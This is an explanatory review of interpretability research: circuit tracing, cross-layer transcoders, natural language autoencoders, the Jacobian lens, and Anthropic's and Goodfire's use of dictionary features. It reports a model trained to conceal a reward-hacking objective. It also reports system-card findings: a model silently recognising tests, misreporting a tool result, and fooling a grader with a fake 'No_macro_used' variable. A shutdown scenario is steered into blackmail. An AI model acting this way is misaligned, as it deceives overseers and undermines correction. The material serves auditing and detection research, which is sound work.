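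The graph describes the corrected copy, so the last step is an experiment on the original model. In the example, reversing the sign of the "Texas" group would change its edge to "Say Austin" from 2.0 to −2.0 and lower the total from 4.0 to 0. "Say a capital" would stay at 2.0. If the graph is right, the model should still name a capital, but not Austin.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

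Haiku behaved much as one would expect from such a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "Dallas" features, which weakened "Texas" and "Say Austin" but left "Say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Say a capital", it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does reason in two steps in this case, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside.

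In the best-known result, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could affect the ending by steering towards a different word, but only if they did it at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

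Addition gave the most detailed picture, because researchers can test a feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. Intermediate features represented particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The model needs such intermediate features, which recognise specific pairs of numbers, because a single layer cannot represent the sum directly. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's score is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The scores for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as the scores for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

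When the team suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. The team had also mislabelled some of these features when it looked only at ordinary text, and it suspected that its labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, were worse.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. Some intervention results are also weaker evidence than others, because the procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so some effects in those layers match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's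 answers.

### Open tools and a joint replication

All these results came from a private model, so other groups first had to rebuild the method. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source library called Circuit Tracer for small open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, built an interface on top of the library (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

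That month, Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint replication, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Neel Nanda was a core contributor, less than five months after his team cut back its work on SAEs.

The two-step reasoning about Dallas also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller and weaker model than Haiku. In Lin's demonstration, suppressing the "Texas" step made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. A new case came from Llama 3.2 1B, which has features that mark where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The collaboration described the mechanisms in these small models as often less exciting than those in Haiku.

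Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined a task for which researchers already had a good explanation. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna and others had traced this ability to neurons that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features. The resulting replacement model predicted the same token as GPT-2 59% of the time, similar to Anthropic's result.

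The CLT found relevant features without being told what to look for, but they formed a collection of special cases rather than the general rule that Hanna found by combining many prompts. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14, and Goodfire suspected that many similar features cover the other ranges. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

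According to the joint study, this kind of result comes from training. Sparsity rewards narrow features, and nothing in the loss preserves the geometry of the model's activations. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a form of trigonometry. The graphs for addition contain no helix, only features for particular combinations of digits. A CLT can therefore match a model's answers while breaking up the structure behind them.

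Four teams also compared eleven types of transcoder. On GPT-2, CLTs generally gave better replacement scores than single-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. The teams had hoped to get the same benefit with fewer resources by adding a plain linear connection to single-layer transcoders. This reduced reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 the graphs were usually no better, perhaps because the connection also passed on errors from earlier layers.

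### Adding attention to the graphs

Freezing attention makes the graphs simple to compute, but they cannot explain why a model attended to one word rather than another. For example, when a text introduces Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not how the model found it, which is the interesting question. Ameisen and colleagues said this gap made many of their graphs essentially useless.

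Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem in July. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by computing

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that is looking for information, x_k is the activation at a token it might look at, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. A pair with strengths f and g and directions u and v contributes f × g × (uᵀWv). Researchers can list the pairs by size and see what the head was responding to.

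Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make this hard because information can pass through a different head at each layer or skip the layer's heads altogether. With ten heads per layer, two features five layers apart have 11⁵ possible routes between them, or about 161,000, even before counting the tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by going back to SAEs, with one on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses a single layer. But this meant that connections through the MLPs were no longer linear, the problem that transcoders had solved.

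In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the team removed this feature from the earlier "Sally" for those heads only, Haiku predicted common aunts' names. The method also confirmed an earlier guess that some heads attend to a "correct answer" feature in multiple-choice questions. Moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice.

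When Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answered whether bananas are yellow, they found no clear evidence that it first recalled the colour and then compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Some attention heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and others responded when they did not match. Changing the inputs to these heads turned a "Yes" into a "No".

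Parts of the explanation are still missing. Tokens compete for a head's attention, and the method cannot automatically show why the head attended less to some of them. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid how the model identified the correct answer. Fudan University's OpenMOSS group has since worked on tracing circuits with sparse attention.

### Does a CLT work the way the model does?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is trained to produce the same MLP outputs as the model, but it may not compute them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call this the problem of mechanistic faithfulness, and one of their examples shows it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features activating one another. The CLT merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the single-layer transcoders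 also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does this, the CLT's graph is inaccurate because it leaves this out.

An August 2025 study used a toy model to examine the same problem, and a February 2026 post argued that training pushes CLTs towards unfaithful circuits. The loss function can create this pressure. Suppose a model detects something at layer 5 and writes a result, then reads that result at layer 10 and writes another. A faithful CLT would use two features. But if the second result always follows from the first in the training data, one feature at layer 5 can write both. With c = 1 and every strength and length equal to 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52, for two features and tanh(√2), or about 0.89, for a single feature with two directions. The predictions are equally accurate, so training favours the single feature,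 and the graph shows one step where the model takes two. This advantage shrinks if the model sometimes reaches the second step by another route.

Interventions are the main safeguard against this. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much removing it would change other features in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change to the original model and its corrected copy, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and larger dictionaries did not help. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects within a few layers than for the long chains that make results such as planning interesting.

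In the joint replication, the teams trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the whole replacement model predict text more like the original. Its predictions did get closer, but the average replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The collaboration also raised the possibility of replacing transcoders with sparse mixtures of linear transforms. Each unit in a mixture applies a whole linear transformation to its input when it is active, so one unit might handle a family of cases that a transcoder splits among many features. In August 2025, the advantages and disadvantages of this approach were still unclear.

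### Missing parts and false connections

Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had probably learned little about text this unusual. This is a serious limitation for safety work because jailbreaks often use unusual text.

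The graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The team found this by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph for either prompt alone would not have shown this suppression unless the researchers already knew which inactive features to include.

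Other features are too narrow. The team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this for one prompt, but it takes a lot of work and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

A more ambitious goal is a single map of connections that holds for every prompt. Virtual weights through the residual stream are the same on every prompt, so they seem to provide one. But millions of features share the same residual stream, and interference can give two features a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. The remedy that Ameisen and colleagues propose is to multiply the weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active together:

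adjusted weight = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here E is the average over many tokens. An accidental connection between features that never occur together becomes zero, and more of the remaining connections made sense to the researchers. But the formula also removes real connections through which one feature keeps another off, since the two are never active together either. Limiting the map to one narrow subject worked better, and for addition, most of the connections were interpretable.

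### A change of tool within dictionary learning

CLTs extended dictionary learning. A CLT still describes a model with a few active features out of millions, and its loss still trades accuracy against sparsity. It also shares defects with SAEs, including features that are too narrow and activity that the dictionary fails to capture. Anthropic kept using SAEs in its attention work and was still using CLT features in 2026.

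The larger change was in what Anthropic wanted a dictionary for. In 2023 and 2024, much of the interest was in how complete a list of concepts it could provide. In the circuit papers, a dictionary is valuable if it helps explain how a model reached a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs for this purpose but expected better methods to replace them, and they thought even graphs of ordinary neurons would give useful insights. Their long-term aim was a map of interpretable parts and connections that is valid for all inputs, and they acknowledged that graphs for single prompts fall short of it.

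This change only partly answers Google DeepMind's objection. Researchers using a probe would have found the planning result only if they had already thought to look for planned words. But the scores in the circuit papers measure how well a graph represents the model, not whether it helps anyone do a practical task better than a simpler method would. In the joint study, Nanda and Jack Lindsey proposed tests of practical usefulness. One was to compare how much different tools shorten the time researchers take to find and confirm the correct explanation of a new behaviour.

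## What has Anthropic done with dictionary features since the circuit papers?

Anthropic still uses dictionary features, mainly to investigate strange behaviour in its own models and to check results from other tools. In 2026 it published two small studies on making features easier to work with. But most of its larger papers since late 2025 are about other methods, and some of these methods do tasks that its researchers once used SAEs for.

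### The auditing game

Anthropic's most direct comparison of SAEs with rival methods is close to the kind of test Nanda and Lindsey had proposed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective so that others could try to discover it.

The objective was to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first added invented documents to the model's pretraining data. These discussed a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them, not just notice the chocolate.

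A team including Bricken later gave the investigation to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to worry that an SAE may be a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating text.

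They reran the game with a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave it different combinations of tools. One tool was an SAE trained only on general data. Another was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The agent could also talk to the target model and, in some runs, search its training data by meaning.

| Training data the agent could search | Search without SAE or NLA | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
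|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No reliable improvement | Agent could find the hidden objective |
| Pretraining data only | Did well | No reliable improvement | No benefit |
| All training data | Did worse than with pretraining data only | No reliable improvement | Improved |

More data made the search worse because the agent expected to find the cause in the later stages of training and spent its time there. When it had only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

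The SAE had features for parts of the behaviour, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, which connects the separate habits. The NLA was better at identifying that connection, but it did not help the agent find significantly more of the habits.

The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from the invented documents, while the SAE's training included none of them. A company auditing its own model could train an SAE on the model's real training data, and Bricken's result suggests that this would help. But a company with that data can also search it directly, which is simpler and worked well here. Marks, who also co-wrote this study, had objected that Google DeepMind's probing experiment did not test what people claim for SAEs. An open-ended investigation is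 a much closer test of those claims, and the SAE still did not help.

### Dictionary features in audits of released models

Anthropic also audits its models before release and publishes the results in documents called system cards. The interpretability findings in them come from several methods, and SAE features have seldom been the only evidence for a finding.

| Model | Finding | What carried it |
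|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests | A vector from one pair of prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answered English prompts in other languages because of faulty training data | NLA, then inspection of the data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reported its own answer instead of a tool's | NLA, then an attribution graph of SAE features |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recognised some tests without saying so | NLA |
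| Claude Mythos Preview | Tried to mislead a grader | NLA |

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

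SAE features contributed more to the case of the ignored tool. The user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and was looking back at it. An attribution graph built on SAE features supported this, since an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call influenced the final answer more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

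In the Mythos Preview case, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was treating the variable as a way to fool the grader, although none of this appeared in its written output.

These cases fit Nanda's view that SAEs are weak when researchers already know which concept they want. To change how strongly Opus 4.6 recognised tests, the auditors again subtracted activations on one prompt from activations on another rather than relying on a dictionary. When nobody knew what to look for, the first idea in the Opus 4.6 audit often came from the NLA, although SAEs should have had the advantage there. SAE features then provided evidence about the mechanism that the NLA could not.

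Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for tools of this kind has grown. He cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors who rely on written reasoning would therefore miss more.

### Choosing between similar features

Anthropic's researchers were meanwhile trying to fix some practical problems with features. One is that two features can look alike but do different things. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner give an example from cross-layer transcoders. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", several features for green are active. Two of them respond to similar texts, directly promote similar words and are at similar depths in the model.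 But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

The two features have different effects because they act on different later features. The feature that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

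Goel and colleagues therefore proposed describing a feature partly by its strongest downstream connections, as ranked by the adjusted virtual weights from *Circuit Tracing*. To test the idea, they collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when it was suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one.

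The score was the normalised rank of the correct feature:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
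| All three | 0.355 |

Labelling a feature the usual way, by reading the texts that activate it, was thus only slightly better than guessing, partly because the researchers chose features that cannot be told apart this way. Downstream connections helped, but with four candidates, a score of 0.355 still means the correct feature ranked only about second on average. Ten groups are also too few for the gap between 0.381 and 0.355 to mean much.

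The method is also useful in audits. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. An auditor who chose a desperation feature to monitor by label alone could easily have picked one that has no effect on what the model does.

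### Averaging over a whole turn

The other practical problem is the number of features. An SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token, so if 100 are active per token, a 500-token response gives an auditor 50,000 activations to look through. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour but say that reading transcripts with them is unwieldy. For the Opus 4.6 system card, the team had reduced this work by comparing contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

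Der and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Each turn, whatever its length, then has a single short list of features. They trained this turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using a public set of conversations.

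In one conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of the correct answer, 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An auditor would find the second description more useful. The improvement also held for turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

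Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of feature, and 77% of the time it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn. But when it used the features to pick out a turn from ten random ones, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. Ordinary features often reveal a specific word or phrase from the turn, and averaging blurs these details.

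An auditor might reasonably accept that trade and go back to ordinary features once a turn looks suspicious. However, both scores measure how well features describe a text, which the auditor could read directly. They do not show whether turn-averaged features reveal something about a model that its text leaves out.

### Natural language autoencoders

NLAs are Anthropic's most direct alternative to SAEs. Like SAEs, they compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of text rather than a list of feature strengths.

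An NLA consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients do not pass through written text. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that give better reconstructions more likely.

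This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier style. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. To look for a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

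Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. When the team repeated the "rabbit" experiment on Opus 4.6, the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to say "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. Steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In a harder case, they edited descriptions to say that the model would be penalised, rather than rewarded, for even numbers. Opus 4.6 then gave more of the odd numbers the user had asked for, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

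#### What the descriptions get wrong

NLAs confabulate, meaning their descriptions contain false details presented with apparent confidence. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description wrongly included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a relevant source, among the things the text mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

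Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but not a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this indirectly by measuring how often the NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They looked at the descriptions for 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of them suggested this. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

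The rate fell or stayed the same when the team made the test prompts more realistic. It also moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model towards or away from recognising tests. This is good evidence that the NLA tracks something real, but the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail scenario, the NLA showed suspicion in fewer responses than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens examined, out of several thousand in a response, usually missed the relevant passage.

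#### The complaints about SAEs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues criticize SAEs because they can describe an activation only with entries from a fixed dictionary, which has gaps that are hard to predict. They also object that someone has to study examples to work out what each feature means, and that SAEs may miss information that a model does not store as a sum of directions.

They also concede that SAEs and attribution graphs have some advantages over NLAs. An SAE applies a simple operation to the activation, which leaves less room for fabrication than a language model does. NLAs also do not explain how a model combines its representations across layers, which is the purpose of attribution graphs. In the team's tests, SAE features generally agreed with the NLA's descriptions and served as a check on them.

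The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. That is well below the 3,800 hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a large CLT on a smaller model, though the NLA figure leaves out the initial training on summaries. Using an NLA is the compute-intensive part, because it writes around 500 tokens for every activation. The team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, while SAEs and probes might run on all of a model's activations during training.

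### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other large project of 2026, the Jacobian lens, describes an activation with a short list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later.

The method builds on the logit lens, an older technique that takes an activation from the middle of a model and treats it as if it came from the last layer. This works badly in early layers, where the model uses different directions for the same information. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly:

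J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average E covers many pairs of tokens from 1,000 prompts. Averaging matters because a single prompt would mix a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that context. The lens then turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

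scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into predictions, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, such as "orange".

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the model's output.

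#### A dictionary without dictionary learning

The token directions form a dictionary, although nobody trained it to reconstruct activations. There are more directions than the activation has dimensions, so many combinations of them can add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues use sparsity to choose among these combinations, as an SAE does. They define the "J-space" as the set of points that a few token directions, usually no more than 25, can form with strengths of zero or more. They find the part of an activation that lies in this space by searching for the small combination of directions that best matches the activation, as in sparse coding.

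An invented example shows why the sparse step is useful. Suppose the directions for "soccer" and "football" each have length 1 and overlap by 0.8, and an activation is exactly twice the "soccer" direction. The activation's overlap is 2.0 with "soccer" and 1.6 with "football", so both seem to be present. A sparse combination needs only "soccer", with a strength of 2.

Every entry in this dictionary comes with a label, which is an advantage over an SAE. But the entries cover only single tokens, and many concepts need several, though the paper also explores extensions to longer phrases. The J-space part also never accounts for more than 10% of the activation's variance, while the dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet account for at least 65%.

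The small part the J-space covers has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". Across many such swaps, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The team then split a general vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of the vector's variance, and the rest. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

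The lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so some connection to the model's answers is expected. The result still casts some doubt on the idea that a dictionary is better the more variance it explains. Most of what an SAE reconstructs may matter little for the thoughts a model can report, which are often the ones an auditor wants to know about.

The lens has also helped in tests of misaligned behaviour. It returned words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model recognised an evaluation, and removing the corresponding directions sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the same kind of objective as in the auditing game, the lens returned "reward" and "bias". The SAE had missed this general idea, although the two experiments did not compare the methods directly.

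### What a count of Anthropic's posts can show

Anthropic publishes most of this research on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's feed, lists 29 posts from 1 October 2024 to 6 July 2026. The table groups them by main method. The dictionary-methods category includes work on SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs, as well as studies of their flaws.

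| Main method | October 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary methods | 15 | 3 |
| Other methods | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed, or not clear from the summary | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 11 |

All three dictionary posts in the later period are short updates: the two from May and June 2026, and one from October 2025 on visual features and how to initialise dictionaries. The five posts on other methods are about NLAs, the Jacobian lens, a viewer for attention heads, a test of whether models can report on their own internal states, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

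Five posts are hard to classify. For example, in the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates an early theory of transformers in terms of features. His restatement depends on the idea behind dictionary learning but not necessarily on a trained dictionary. According to the feed's summary, an April 2026 study of emotion concepts found that Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotions that influence its output, but the summary doesn't mention the method used to find them. Even if all five were dictionary posts, the share of dictionary posts would still fall from 17 of 18 to 6 of 11.

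The count is a poor guide to how much Anthropic uses dictionaries, though. It gives a two-page note the same weight as a paper that took many people months, and it leaves out tools that work so well that nobody writes about them. The NLA paper, for example, counts as "other" but uses SAE features to check its results. The shift also didn't involve one team replacing another. Ameisen, the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, worked on both NLAs and the Jacobian lens, as did Lindsey.

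In December 2026, Lindsey confirmed that the interpretability team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had focused mainly on breaking models into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact, using tools such as SAEs and CLTs. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. It has also helped investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems.

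## What did Goodfire keep, and what did it change?

Goodfire kept building dictionaries after the 2025 cutback, but it withdrew the product built on them. In its newest dictionaries, a feature covers a small group of directions instead of a single one. The company has also invested in methods that need no dictionary of activations, including one that breaks up a model's weights and another that uses signals from inside a model to train it.

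Goodfire is a San Francisco start-up and a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its founders include Tom McGrath, who previously started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024 to build tools for inspecting and editing AI models. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's announcement, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

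The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability works, and so do some of the people who praise it. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. It also quotes Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, who said that Goodfire's tools had helped extract new biological concepts from the institute's DNA model. Anthropic had just invested in Goodfire, and the Arc Institute was one of its earliest partners.

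### Selling access to features

Goodfire's first product, from September 2024, was a chat interface for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Users could see which SAE features had contributed to a response, then strengthen or suppress them and watch the response change. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE took the residual stream at layer 19 as input, and Claude labeled each feature from examples of text that activated it.

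An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would also damage whatever the SAE had missed. Goodfire avoided this by adding the reconstruction error back. If f is the original list of feature strengths and f̃ is the edited list, the new activation is

x̃ = x + D(f̃ − f)

Raising one feature from 0 to 4 therefore adds four times its direction and changes nothing else. To suggest features worth changing, the interface estimated how much a small change in each feature's strength would raise the next token's score relative to the average score of all tokens.

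Goodfire found that an SAE trained on real chat conversations gave better features for steering than one trained on web text. It suspected that many features that control a chat model's style are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. Google DeepMind's team ran into a similar problem six months later.

Steering was also uneven. Some features reliably changed the output, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The SAE often contained several near-copies of a feature. Strengthening one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it often required suppressing several.

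Goodfire next offered the same abilities to programmers through Ember, a service that let their software find and change features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire released the dictionaries behind Ember in January 2025. A later version, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, let users create and edit images by changing features in an image model.

In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that programming with features could be much more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. Prompting and fine-tuning soon both outperformed SAEs at steering on AxBench, a Stanford benchmark, which gave reason to doubt that claim, although AxBench did not test Goodfire's own SAEs.

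In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to both posts saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice, so the withdrawal does not show that customers found steering useless. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of software services, the company has been moving this work into a new platform called Silico, which also covers life sciences and robotics.

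### Dictionaries for a reasoning model

In April 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and described them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Some of the features represented a behavior people had noticed in R1's writing, where it backtracks and tries another approach.

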